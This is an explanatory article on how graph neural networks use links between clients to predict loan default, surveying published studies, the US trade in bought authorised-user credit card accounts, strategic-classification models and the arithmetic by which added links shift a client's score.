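# Attacks on graph neural networks that predict client default, and defences against falsified links

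## How do lenders use links between clients to predict default?

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and lenders use it to decide whether to lend, how much and on what terms. Failure to repay is called default, but studies define it differently. One bank counts several missed payments in a row within six months of the application, while a Korean rating agency follows the definition in the Basel II banking rules. Most scores depend only on the applicant's own record. Some newer models also use data about people and firms linked to the applicant, such as those who send them money, guarantee their debts, trade with them or appear on the loan form as a contact. Many of these models are graph neural networks (GNNs). They can rank borrowers more accurately than older models, but anyone who can add or remove a link may be able to manipulate the score.

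*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes traditional credit scores as using identity, address history, past and present loans with their payment histories, and any default or bankruptcy proceedings. At the other extreme are scores that use shopping habits, web tracking, location and social media. The company Lenddo asked applicants for their Facebook login details, and its patent lists an applicant's friends among the data to collect. Consumer advocates have objected that such scoring can be unfair or discriminatory. Research on default prediction mostly uses financial or contractual links.

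A client graph is a network whose nodes are clients or accounts. A link joins two nodes related by, for example, a transfer, a guarantee or a declared contact. Linked clients are neighbours, and a client's degree is its number of neighbours. A link can have a direction (who paid whom) and its own data, such as amounts and dates.

ROC AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Credit analysts often restate AUC as the Gini index, or accuracy ratio, which equals 2 × AUC − 1.

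The other measure, PR-AUC, suits rare outcomes. When a lender flags its riskiest applicants, precision is the share of flagged applicants who default, and recall is the share of all defaulters whom the lender flagged. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the lender flags more people. A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of defaulters in the data, so if 8% of clients default, a PR-AUC of 0.25 is about three times what a random ranking would score.

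### From neighbours' data to a score

A GNN computes a node's prediction from the node's own data and from data passed along its links. The step that combines the neighbours' data is called aggregation. In its simplest form it is an average:

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} x_j}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \sigma(m_i W)$$

$x_j$ is a list of numbers that describes client $j$, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of client $i$'s neighbours and $|\mathcal{N}_i|$ is the client's degree, so $m_i$ is the plain average of the neighbours' numbers. $W$ is a table of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $\hat{x}_i$ is client $i$'s new description.

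Leave out $W$ and $\sigma$ for a moment, and let $x$ be a single number, the share of bills that a client paid late last year. Anna has two neighbours, Boris (0.2) and Clara (0.6), so one round of aggregation gives her 0.4. A second round repeats the operation on the new numbers. Boris's neighbours are Anna, who always paid on time (0), and Dmitri, who never did (1), so Boris now has 0.5. Clara's only neighbour is Anna, so Clara has 0. Anna's second-round number is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, and all of it comes from Dmitri, with whom she has never had any dealings. Written out in general, with $W$ and $\sigma$ still left out, two rounds give

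$$\hat{\hat{x}}_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_j|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_j} x_k$$

so a client $k$ who is two steps away through $j$ enters with weight $1/(|\mathcal{N}_i||\mathcal{N}_j|)$. Each further round reaches one step further.

After the first round, Anna's number no longer included her own payment record, which would make no sense in a credit model. Real models therefore keep the client's own data by counting the client among its own neighbours or by merging its old description with the aggregated one. They can also replace the average with a sum, a maximum or a weighted average with learned weights, which is called attention. After the last round, a final layer turns the client's numbers into a probability of default. Training adjusts all the weights to fit these probabilities to the outcomes of past loans.

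### A bank's transfer graph

*EWS-GCN* (Sukharev, Shumovskaia and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to data from what it describes as a large European bank. Most of the team worked in risk modelling at Sberbank. Their graph has about 100 million clients and 10 billion links, where a link means that two clients have transferred money to each other. The graph is meant to capture social connections, so shops are not nodes, and card purchases are treated as part of the client's own data. To score a client, the model uses the last year of activity, the client's neighbours and the neighbours of those neighbours. The average degree is close to a hundred, so two steps can bring in thousands of people.

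Purchases and transfers are both sequences of amounts, currencies and times, and they vary in length. A recurrent neural network processes each sequence item by item and condenses it into a list of numbers of fixed length. The network is first trained to predict default from a client's own transactions, then used to encode client $i$'s transactions as $x_i$ and the transfers between clients $i$ and $j$ as $e_{ij}$.

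The model then has to decide how much each neighbour counts. A plain average treats a spouse and a one-off buyer of a used bicycle alike. EWS-GCN computes the weight of each link from the transfers alone:

$$\alpha_{ij}^k = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}([e_{ij}W_E]_k)}{\sum_{l \in \mathcal{N}_i} \mathrm{ReLU}([e_{il}W_E]_k)}$$

$W_E$ is a table of learned weights, and $k$ numbers the separate channels into which the model divides the data, so that a neighbour can count for much in one channel and for nothing in another. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A link whose transfers give a negative value drops out of that channel, and the weights of the remaining links add up to one. The two clients' purchases play no part in the weight, because the authors judged that transfers carry most of the information about how similar two clients are. The purchases do enter the next step,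 where the model sums the neighbours' descriptions with these weights:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij} \odot (x_j W_X)$$

$W_X$ is a second learned table, and $\odot$ is channel-by-channel multiplication. A small recurrent unit merges $a_i$ with the client's old description $x_i$. The model repeats the whole round with the same weights, and three rounds worked best.

The training set contained 500,000 loan applications, of which 10% ended in default, and the test set contained 50,000 later ones, of which 20% did. The two sets were three months apart and had no clients in common. During training, the authors deliberately made the data less complete to improve accuracy and save memory. For each client, the model received a random sample of 20 to 25 neighbours and 15 to 20 neighbours of neighbours, at most 500 clients in all, and the authors randomly deleted up to a quarter of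 the transactions. They did not test what happens when somebody chooses which transfers to add or delete.

A recurrent network that used only the client's own transactions reached a ROC AUC of 0.8775, while EWS-GCN, which also used the graph, reached 0.8926. The standard error of each figure is about 0.0015. The first model ranks a defaulter and a non-defaulter in the wrong order about 12.3% of the time, and the second about 10.7%. EWS-GCN's developers consider even a difference of 0.004 significant for a bank with millions of clients.

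In the same experiments, the score of LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees and uses no neural network, rose from 0.8638 to 0.8830 when it was given hand-made statistics of the graph, such as degree and centrality. Links therefore helped even without a GNN, although they helped more with one. EWS-GCN benefited from links only when its recurrent network was first trained on clients' own transactions. When EWS-GCN was trained from scratch, it scored 0.8620, below the model that had no graph.

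In earlier work by the same group, links improved default prediction less. *Linking Bank Clients using Graph Neural Networks Powered by Rich Transactional Data* (Shumovskaia, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2020) used data on 86 million clients and about 4 billion links, mainly to predict which pairs of clients would transfer money in the next three months. It also tested default prediction on about 100,000 clients. A GNN with plain averaging improved the Gini index by 0.8% over a recurrent network without links. Weighting each neighbour by the predicted probability of a future transfer raised the gain to 1.4%. If those are percentage points, the gains are about 0.004 and 0.007 in ROC AUC, compared with 0.015 for EWS-GCN.

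### Guarantees, contacts, card clients and look-alikes

Small firms in East Asia often cannot meet a bank's criteria on their own, so they guarantee one another's loans. A firm that signs a guarantee must repay if the borrower does not, so one firm's trouble can spread to others. In *Risk Guarantee Prediction in Networked-Loans* (2020), Cheng, Wang and colleagues describe a paper producer that failed to repay 0.7 million in December 2015. Two of its guarantors fell behind four months later, and the trouble then spread through one of them to a paper distributor. Their model, DGANN, combines attention over neighbours with a recurrent network over time. They tested it on 112,872 companies and 124,957 guarantees from a major financial institution, and report that it runs in a working risk-management system.

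For each guarantee, DGANN predicts whether the guarantor will fail to pay if the borrower defaults, which differs from predicting default in the ordinary sense. For 2016, its ROC AUC was 0.851, compared with 0.766 for a version that used only loan features. A large effect is not very surprising here, because the link is a legal obligation to pay.

Emergency contacts are a much weaker tie. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022) published DGraph, a graph of 3.7 million users of the Chinese lending platform Finvolution and 4.3 million links between them. Each link means that one user named the other as an emergency contact, and the platform requires at least one contact before each loan. The dataset marks 1.3% of the 1.2 million users who had borrowed as "fraudsters", meaning only that they left a loan unpaid long after the due date and ignored repeated reminders. Many lenders would call this default,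 so DGraph is closer to credit scoring than its usual description as a fraud dataset suggests.

On DGraph, a neural network without links reached a ROC AUC of 0.723. A GNN with plain averaging reached 0.751, and TGAT, a GNN that also uses the times at which users named their contacts, reached 0.792. Average precision, a common estimate of PR-AUC, rose from 0.027 to 0.044. Some of the signal comes from the number of contacts alone, since good payers had named 1.73 other users on average and non-payers only 0.75. Two thirds of the users had never borrowed, but when Huang and colleagues removed them all, the averaging GNN's ROC AUC fell to about 0.72, roughly the level of the network without links.

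Wu, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (*CDGAT*, 2023) used transfers between credit card clients of the Macau branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China to predict default. Their model is more likely to sample neighbours linked to a client by large transfers, and it weights the sampled neighbours by their influence. They report that it outperformed ordinary baselines and several other GNNs.

A graph can also link clients who have had no dealings with each other. *Graph Neural Networks for Default Risk Prediction and Recommendation* (2025), a thesis from the University of Technology Sydney, aggregates information from similar records to make up for missing data. Such links are based on the borrowers' own data, so a borrower who wants a different neighbour has to change what the lender records about him.

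### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Newer work combines several types of link. In 2025, Yuan, Liu and colleagues predicted default among users of Tencent's mobile payment service from two graphs, one of payments to merchants and one of transfers between users (*Dynamic Graph Learning with Static Relations for Credit Risk Assessment*). They found that users keep sending money to the same few people, so their model uses the dates of purchases but not of transfers. Combining the graphs can reveal, for example, a possible cash-out, in which a user makes several purchases from one merchant in a short time and then receives a transfer.

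On the smaller of their two datasets, with about 459,000 users to score, the best model using only merchant payments reached a ROC AUC of 0.8046, and the best using only transfers reached 0.7970. Their combined model reached 0.8215. On the larger dataset, transfers alone gave 0.8468, well above the 0.8011 from merchant payments, and the combination gave 0.8553. It is hard to say how much the links contribute to these scores, because the two graphs supply different data about each user and the study has no model without links. The choice of aggregation also mattered. Among the models using only transfers in the smaller dataset, a plain GCN (graph convolutional network) scored only 0.7601, which the authors suggest may be because it neglects the client's own features.

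*DefaultGNN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses trade between firms to predict default. Its data come from Korean electronic tax invoices for 2018 to 2023. The graph for 2021 alone has 985,320 firms and 54.8 million links, and 0.79% of the firms defaulted in the following year. Firms that traded with a defaulted partner, as seller or buyer, defaulted more often themselves. Their risk was much higher when that partner accounted for at least half of their monthly volume, while small trades had a much weaker effect. The model therefore keeps one graph for the seller's exposure and one for the buyer's, and weights each link by its share of the firm's sales or purchases in that month.

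The accuracy ratio for 2021 was 0.583 (ROC AUC 0.792), compared with 0.409 (ROC AUC 0.705) for logistic regression on the firms' own attributes. Adding simple counts of defaulted partners to that regression raised its accuracy ratio only to 0.412. Kim and colleagues conclude that simple features cannot capture the structure of the graph, but these counts are crude because they leave out each partner's size and everything two steps away. DGANN, previously used on guarantees, had an accuracy ratio of 0.533 on these invoices, slightly below the 0.540 of a plain GCN, so the best design for one kind of link may not be the best for another.

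The same study has the most direct evidence of practical value. Its authors worked with Techfin Ratings, a licensed Korean rating agency, to add DefaultGNN's output to the agency's existing score and simulate loan approvals. The share of companies approved rose from 51.57% to 58.52%, while the default rate among them stayed at 0.41%. For sole proprietors, the approval rate rose from 36.13% to 47.24% and the default rate fell from 0.14% to 0.11%. These results call for some caution because staff of the agency and of the company that owns the invoice data are among the authors. The evaluation data also starts in 2018, so it overlaps in time with the 2018 to 2020 training data, although the authors describe it as unseen.

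### Where links add little

Yang and Vasistha (2026), in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, report a much less favourable result for GNNs. They used the public Home Credit dataset, with 307,511 loan applications and a default rate of about 8%, and built a graph of some 31 million nodes and more than 50 million links. Their best GNN reached a ROC AUC of 0.7506 and a PR-AUC of 0.2291, while LightGBM, using ordinary tables of features, reached 0.7690 and 0.2540. The graph improved on LightGBM alone only when they fed the GNN's description of each client into LightGBM, which then reached 0.7816 and 0.2807.

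The links in this graph join a client to his own earlier applications, instalments, card balances and credit-bureau records, but not to other clients. The study is therefore good evidence that a GNN on its own is not a better way to process a long credit history, but it provides almost no evidence about whether links between clients help predict default. Without such links in the graph, an attacker could not add a false friend or a sham transfer partner to it.

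The table below sets these results side by side. The accuracy ratios from Kim and colleagues appear as ROC AUC.

| Study | Links | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukharev and colleagues | transfers between bank clients | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2016 data | loan guarantees | 0.766 | 0.851 |
| Huang and colleagues | emergency contacts | 0.723 | 0.792 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 data | invoices between firms | 0.705 | 0.792 |
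| Yang and Vasistha | a client's own past records | 0.769 | 0.782 |

The studies differ in what they predict and in how strong their baselines are, so the rows can't be used to rank the kinds of link. Still, the gain from links tends to be larger when the lender has less data about the client. It is small for a bank that has a year of card transactions. It is large in DGraph, where each user has 17 attributes and about half of the values are missing, and in the Korean study, which had no financial statements.

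Yang and Vasistha found that the graph hardly changed the scores of applicants with strong, consistent repayment histories, but did change the scores of some applicants with sparse or complicated ones. If neighbouring clients affect scores in the same way, a lender could gain one or two points of ROC AUC overall and still have some clients whose scores depend heavily on their links.

### The vocabulary of attacks

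A structural attack changes the links in a graph in order to alter a model's output. For example, a firm might invent invoices with a financially healthy trading partner to improve its score. A feature attack changes a node's own data, such as declared income, but not the links. An injection attack adds new nodes with their own links, such as newly opened accounts, and leaves existing links unchanged.

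Attacks also differ in when they happen. Evasion changes the data a trained model uses to score a client. Poisoning changes the data used to train the model, so it damages the model itself. In a client graph, the same false transfer could do both if it affects this year's score and then stays in the records used for next year's training.

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, unlike a black-box attacker. The budget is the maximum number or cost of changes the attacker may make, for example five added links. Without a budget, an attacker could rewrite the whole graph and get nearly any score.

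Adversarial training means training a model on examples that an attack has altered. The random deletions in EWS-GCN are not adversarial training, because they are not chosen to harm the model. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a known defence, so it is a much harder test than an attack designed for an unprotected model. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction.

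## Which links can borrowers falsify, and do they?

How easily a borrower can falsify a link depends mostly on who creates it and whether the other party has to agree. A borrower can falsify some links by writing a few words on a form, while others require a second person to accept liability for a debt. The table compares six kinds of link in general terms because the details vary between lenders and countries.

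| Link | Who creates it | Must the other party agree? | Cost | What the lender can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The sender | Usually not | Fees, time and the money itself, unless it comes back | Amount, date and accounts, but not the reason for the payment |
| Loan guarantee | The guarantor, by signing a contract | Yes | Liability for the debt, which falls on the guarantor | The contract and the guarantor's finances |
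| Declared contact | The borrower, on the loan form | Usually not | Almost nothing | Whether the contact exists and answers, but hardly how close the two people are |
| Shared device or address | The lender, from log-in data and forms | No | Low for a shared phone, higher for a change of address | Device records and proof of address |
| Authorised user on a card | The card issuer, at the account holder's request | The account holder must | $325 to $4,000 per account at one US seller, with no liability for the card's debts | That the person is an authorised user, but usually not whether he is a relative or a stranger |
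| Computed similarity | The lender's software | No | Whatever it takes to change the borrower's own record | The income, employment and other data behind the similarity |

A guarantee is the hardest of these links to fake. Even if a guarantor signs only to improve the borrower's score, the lender can still collect from him after a default. That protection is weak when two struggling firms guarantee each other.

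Declared contacts are the easiest links for borrowers to falsify. In DGraph, borrowers who repaid named more contacts than those who did not, so a model trained on such data could favour a borrower merely for naming more people.

Transfers fall in between. A bank knows that the money moved, but not whether the two people are otherwise connected. A single payment may count for little in a model such as EWS-GCN, which weights each link by a year of transfers, so imitating a long relationship convincingly would probably take time as well as money.

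Faking a computed similarity counts as a feature attack, even though it gives the borrower new neighbours.

A borrower can also keep a real link out of the graph, for example by not naming a friend who is in debt. This is harder for a lender to check, because a missing link leaves no record to verify.

### What attackers want and what they know

The simplest aim is to get a single loan. The applicant needs a score just above the lender's threshold, and he can change only his own links and perhaps persuade a few friends to change theirs. Other attackers want approvals for a whole group, such as a broker who charges clients for better scores or a ring that plans to borrow and disappear. A group can link its members to one another, use the same helpful accounts for many applicants and split the cost. But a lender may notice when dozens of applicants share the same few neighbours.

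Applicants and brokers usually don't know the model. An applicant learns only whether the lender approved the loan and on what terms. He knows his own links and something about his friends' finances, but not their scores or all of their neighbours. Those neighbours also affect his score if the model uses two rounds of aggregation. He is therefore a black-box attacker who sees only a small part of the graph, and he can change only a few links. A broker is better placed because he sees the results of many applications and can learn which links tend to help.

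### Paying to join a stranger's credit card

The best-documented case of borrowers buying links comes from the United States. A credit card holder there can name an authorised user, who may use the card but has no legal liability for the charges. The card's payment history then appears on the credit records of both people. The main study of the practice, by three Federal Reserve economists, is Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*

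The rule behind the practice was meant to help married women, who had complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. Since 1975, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B has required lenders to report an account for a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider that account when the spouse applies for credit. The rule does not appear to require reports on other authorised users, according to America's Credit Unions' *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting*. But lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which were spouses. Scoring models could not distinguish the two groups, so the widely used FICO score traditionally gave authorised-user accounts the same weight as a person's own.

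A new authorised user of a credit card account received its full history, so someone who had never borrowed could acquire years of punctual payments almost at once. From 2007, companies sold this as "piggybacking credit". Avery and colleagues cite industry estimates that a buyer paid $1,000 to $2,000 and that the account holder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer received neither the card nor the account number, but the account holder still took some risk, because a buyer who got a card from the issuer could legally run up charges.

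To estimate the effect, the economists used a nationally representative sample of credit records from June 2003. Of the 232,467 records with enough information to score, 35% already included at least one authorised-user account. The economists had no access to the commercial formulas, so they used a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate them. It ranks people from 0 to 100, and one point is roughly equal to five FICO points. Its three scorecards add up points for features such as the age of the oldest account. Neither this model nor the commercial scoring models were GNNs.

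The economists then added one imaginary authorised-user account to every record. The account dated from March 1987 and had a limit of $15,000, a balance of $1 and no late payments. Its age and limit put it at the 90th percentile, so the results are close to the most a buyer could hope for.

| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Gain in FICO points, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 |
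| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 97 |
| Oldest account less than two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 112 |

Gains of this size could change a lender's decision. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers moved up to prime. Among subprime borrowers with at most two accounts of their own, half moved up at least one category. The extra account helped borrowers with bad records much less. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies in the past two years moved up. About 1% of all scores fell, because the extra account moved some people from the scorecard for short records to a less favourable one.

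The authorised-user accounts that people already had made far less difference, raising their users' scores by 0.49 points on average, with a median change of zero. Avery and colleagues did not measure how many people paid to be added to accounts, which they considered difficult or impossible to find out from credit records.

### FICO's change of course

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, at first decided to ignore authorised-user accounts altogether in the next version, FICO 08. It announced the decision on 5 June 2007, according to Inman's *Fair Isaac ignore authorized user credit card accounts* (2007). Fair Isaac said at the time that it wanted to protect lenders from services that sold credit card histories to applicants.

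American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that several banks relied on the FICO score to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's credit history, and told Fair Isaac they would not use a version that left it out. On 31 July 2008, Fair Isaac (2008) announced that FICO 08 would count authorised-user accounts after all, with a new technique to reduce the effect of tampering. The company estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users. It did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked or how much it reduced the gain from a bought account.

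Leaving the accounts out would have reduced overall accuracy only slightly. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them, its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic fell from 57.1 to 57.0. This statistic is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the shares of bad and good payers who score below any given level. For people with two or fewer accounts of their own, it fell further, from 42.7 to 40.2. These people also had some of the most to gain from a bought account, so a lender who ignores the links loses information about borrowers with a strong reason to falsify them.

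### Lawsuits against the sellers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took several sellers to court. An early defendant, RCA Credit Services, had claimed that piggybacking would always raise a customer's score into the 700s. The FTC argued at trial, with help from a FICO scientist, that this was false.

The most detailed case is the one against BoostMyScore, which the FTC announced in March 2020. The company charged between $325 and $4,000 per account and had taken in more than $6.6 million since 2015. It advertised gains of 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks, which the FTC called unwarranted. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020), the complaint also stated that most mortgage underwriters disregard such accounts, and alleged that the company told cardholders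 to hide the arrangement from their card issuers. BoostMyScore told customers that the practice was legal, but the FTC said it had never determined this, the law firm Orrick (2020) reports. The proposed settlement included a judgment of $6,630,678. Because the defendants could not pay the full amount, the FTC agreed to suspend part of it once they had paid $64,863.

The advertised gain is close to the simulated gain in the Federal Reserve study for people with very short credit histories, and about three times the average gain in that simulation. But the simulation used an unusually good account and a scoring model with no protection against bought accounts. FICO had changed its formula by 2020, so the simulation does not contradict the FTC's allegation that the service failed to improve scores significantly.

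A later case suggests how organised the trade was. In December 2019, the operators of another seller, The Credit Game, paid BoostMyScore's chief executive $152,500 for a list of cardholders willing to add strangers for a fee. The list had 220 people with 524 accounts, according to the complaint quoted in Rhode's *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*. That is about $290 per account. A single borrower would have had trouble finding a suitable stranger, but the sellers had already done the search. The trade has continued, and more recently Colorado forced one company, Personal Tradelines, to stop operating in the state and pay $20,000 in penalties, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Colorado credit repair company shut down for deceptive 'piggybacking' scheme*.

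In graph terms, each customer bought one link to a reliable payer. A scorecard treats the bought account's whole history as the borrower's own, whereas a GNN would usually combine a new neighbour's data with that of the other neighbours, so the measured gains can't be carried over to GNNs. The lenders in these cases also didn't score clients with a graph, so the cases are not evidence that borrowers falsify transfers, guarantees or contacts at lenders that do. Reports that banks declare false loans to improve their ratings are closer to such evidence, but they belong with the attacks on credit rating models.

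### False links and real new relationships

One of the FTC's settlements nearly defines a false link. It bars the sellers from marketing services that try to add an authorised user to someone's credit account unless the user has actual access to it. A mother who adds her daughter to her card and gives her the card has created a real link. The daughter's higher score may well be accurate, since her mother might help her with a debt. A stranger who sells the same entry has no such connection with the buyer, but the two entries can look identical in a credit record.

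The record can be accurate in both cases, since the stranger did add the buyer to the account and a sham transfer does move money. But the relationship that made such records useful for predicting default is missing. For scoring purposes, a link is false when it suggests a relationship that does not exist.

A real new relationship can justify a change in a borrower's score. A small supplier that wins a large, solvent customer has probably become a safer borrower, and a model that uses invoices should raise the supplier's score. Someone who starts to support a heavily indebted brother may have become a riskier borrower. Researchers who add links to a client graph and count every changed score as an error therefore assume that all the new links are false.

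People may also choose their real relationships partly with their score in mind. If a borrower drops a friend who is bad with money, the graph without that link is accurate, but it differs from the one that would have formed if nobody cared about scores.

### When people choose friends for their score

*Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) models this situation mathematically. Each person $i$ has a true creditworthiness $t_i$. Two people who meet learn each other's creditworthiness, and how well they get on is random. People prefer friends who are similar to themselves, and a friendship forms only if both agree. The population is large, any two people are unlikely to meet, and creditworthiness varies widely.

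The lender cannot observe $t_i$, but it has a noisy measurement $y_i$ of each person, such as a financial record, and knows who all of the applicant's friends are. A measurement's precision $c$ is one divided by the variance of its error, so a higher $c$ means a more reliable record.

People get pleasure from their friendships, but they also value a high score, with a weight $\beta$ that is the same for everyone. This makes them choosier about less creditworthy friends. They would also like more friends who are safer borrowers than themselves, but those people have to agree, and they have the opposite incentive. The result is that everyone becomes more selective. If $s$ stands for selectivity, two people who meet become friends with probability

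$$e^{-s(t_i-t_j)^2/2}$$

where $s=1$ if nobody cares about scores. Suppose that an average person would then have $N$ friends. With greater selectivity, this falls to $N/\sqrt{s}$. The lender's best estimate of $t_i$ is a weighted average of the person's own measurement and those of his $n_i$ friends:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{\rho_i}\left[c\,y_i + \frac{cs}{c+s}\sum_{j} y_j\right], \qquad \rho_i = c + \frac{cs}{c+s}\,n_i$$

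The sum is over the person's friends, and $\rho_i$ is the precision of the estimate. Each friend gets less weight than the person's own record, because $cs/(c+s)$ is smaller than $c$. A friend's weight grows with $s$, since selective people resemble their friends more closely.

Selectivity therefore pulls accuracy in two directions. Each friend is more informative, but there are fewer of them. If the average number of friends is put into the formula, the expected precision becomes

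$$c + \frac{cN\sqrt{s}}{c+s}$$

For $s$ above 1, this is higher than its value at $s=1$ only when $s$ is below $c^2$. Wei and colleagues prove that, when $\beta$ is smaller than $N$, the model has an equilibrium where nobody gains by being more or less choosy than the rest and selectivity lies between 1 and $(N/(N-\beta))^2$. On average, scores become more accurate if $c$ is at least $N/(N-\beta)$ and less accurate if $c$ is 1 or below. For $c$ between those two values, the result depends on the exact equilibrium.

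Suppose that $N=20$, $\beta=4$ and selectivity settles at 1.5, which is within the permitted range. The average number of friends then falls from 20 to about 16. If individual records are fairly reliable ($c=4$), the precision of the score rises from 20 to about 21.8, because the lender gains more from similar friends than it loses from having fewer of them. If the records are poor ($c=0.5$), the loss outweighs the gain and precision falls from about 7.2 to 6.6. This is a problem for companies such as Lenddo, which use social data because their applicants lack good financial records.

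The condition for better scores is easier to meet when people have many friends and care much more about their friendships than their score. Wei and colleagues suggest that social scoring may therefore work better in societies with dense social ties. They also note that people with poor credit can be shut out of other people's networks, a harm that accuracy does not measure. In a version of the model with just two types of borrower, people with poor credit avoid even one another. But the threat of exclusion can also lead them to improve their finances, in which case they deserve a higher score.

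All the friendships in the model are real, and the lender knows all of them. It also knows how selective people have become and adjusts its weights to match. A lender with a trained model would have to learn this from new loans, and until then it would use weights fitted to people's earlier behaviour.

The result also requires mutual consent. Wei and colleagues point out that if people could form ties without it, a link to a creditworthy person would reveal little. Declared contacts and one-way transfers often need almost no consent from the other person. Authorised users need the account holder's consent, but this protected the score poorly because consent could be bought. In the model, a creditworthy person refuses a risky friend partly because the friendship would lower his own score. A cardholder had less reason to refuse, since the buyer's other debts did not appear on the cardholder's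 credit record.

### When people change their data instead

*Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks* (Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2022) also uses Lenddo as an example. In strategic classification, people know the rule that will judge them and change their data if they gain more than they lose by doing so. The users in this study change their own features while the links stay fixed, so it does not test false links.

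The study uses a simple GNN in which a user's score depends on a weighted average of her own data $x_i$ and her neighbours' data $\bar{x}_i$:

$$\varphi_i = (1-\alpha_i)x_i + \alpha_i\bar{x}_i$$

The number $\alpha_i$ measures the graph's influence. If it is 0.5, a user who improves her own data by 2 moves the average by only 1. The graph therefore limits what she can achieve alone, but also lets her benefit from her neighbours' changes.

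Suppose the lender approves anyone whose average is at least 0, and no one will change their own number by more than 2. Pavel's number is −2.5 and he has no neighbours, so he can't reach the threshold. Omar's number is 0.6, but half of his average comes from Pavel, so his average is −0.95. He raises his number by 1.9 to 2.5, which brings his average to exactly 0. Nina's number is −3.3, and 60% of her average comes from Omar. Before Omar's change, her average was −0.96, and she would have had to raise her number by 2.4, more than the limit of 2. Omar's change lifts her average to 0.18, so the lender approves her even though she hasn't changed her own number.

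Eilat and colleagues call users like Nina hitchhikers. One user's change can also make it worthwhile for a neighbour to change her data, and then for that neighbour's neighbour. Eilat and colleagues prove that each user changes her data at most once, so the process always ends, but that a single change can set off a chain of changes as long as the number of users.

In a simulation with artificial data, each user had five neighbours of her own class and three of the other. When nobody manipulated their data, the model was most accurate with a graph influence (its reliance on neighbours) of about 0.7. When users did manipulate their data and the model had not allowed for it, accuracy was lowest at about 0.75, close to the best setting for honest users.

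Three further experiments used citation networks, with scientific papers standing in for users and a program simulating their responses. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 52.6% on the Cora network, from 77.1% to 61.1% on CiteSeer and from 91.3% to 19.0% on PubMed. When Eilat and colleagues simulated three rounds of responses during training, accuracy recovered to 77.5%, 75.2% and 82.4%, respectively. These figures indicate how much such behaviour could damage a model under the study's assumptions, but not how borrowers behave.

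Two of those assumptions matter a lot for credit. The first is that users know the model's rule, which most loan applicants do not. The second is that changing one's data never changes the correct answer, so paying off a debt is treated the same as hiding it.

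## Why can a few links change a client's score?

A new link changes the group of clients whose data the model combines, so its effect depends on how the model combines them. The plain average is the easiest case. Suppose that a client has $d$ neighbours and that each neighbour has one number, a risk signal, such as the share of bills he paid late. The average of these signals is $m$. The client then gains $k$ neighbours who all have signal $v$. The old neighbours contribute a total of $dm$ and the new ones $kv$, so the average changes by

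$$\Delta = \frac{dm + kv}{d+k} - m = \frac{k(v-m)}{d+k}$$

The fraction $k/(d+k)$ is the new neighbours' share of the group, and $v-m$ is how far they differ from the old ones. A few links can therefore have a large effect if the client had few to begin with and the new neighbours are unlike the old ones.

Here is an invented example. A lender's model turns the average signal $a$ into a probability of default $p$ with the formula

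$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2 + 4a$$

The left side is the log-odds of default, which is 0 when $p$ is 50% and rises with $p$. A client whose neighbours average 0.6 has log-odds of 0.4, or a 60% predicted chance of default. He adds links to two people who never pay late, so $k=2$ and $v=0$. If he had four neighbours before, the average falls to 0.4 and his predicted chance of default to 40%. If he had 100, the average falls only to 0.588 and his predicted chance to 59%. He would then need 50 such links to reach 40%, because the number of links needed for a given change is proportional to the number of neighbours he already has.

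The effect also depends on the client's starting score. The same drop of 0.8 in the log-odds would take a client from 95% to just under 90%. False links are most useful to somebody already near the lender's threshold.

### Sums, maxima and weights based on transfers

If a model adds up the signals of a client's neighbours without dividing by their number, $k$ new neighbours with signal $v$ change the total by $kv$, however many neighbours the client already has. New neighbours with signal 0, who never pay late, would then change nothing. But if the model first subtracts 0.5 from every signal, safe neighbours become negative. If it then multiplies the total by 0.8 to get the contribution to the log-odds of default, two new neighbours who never pay late lower the log-odds by 0.8. A client's predicted probability of default would fall from 60% to 40%, whether the client started with four neighbours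 or 100.

A sum also lets the model count neighbours, which a plain average can't do, so a borrower in DGraph could get a better score just by naming more contacts.

Some models take a maximum over the client's neighbours. If the model uses the risk of the riskiest neighbour, adding safe neighbours changes nothing, and the client has to remove the riskiest link. If it uses the safety of the safest neighbour instead, one new link can be enough to change the score, however many links the client already has.

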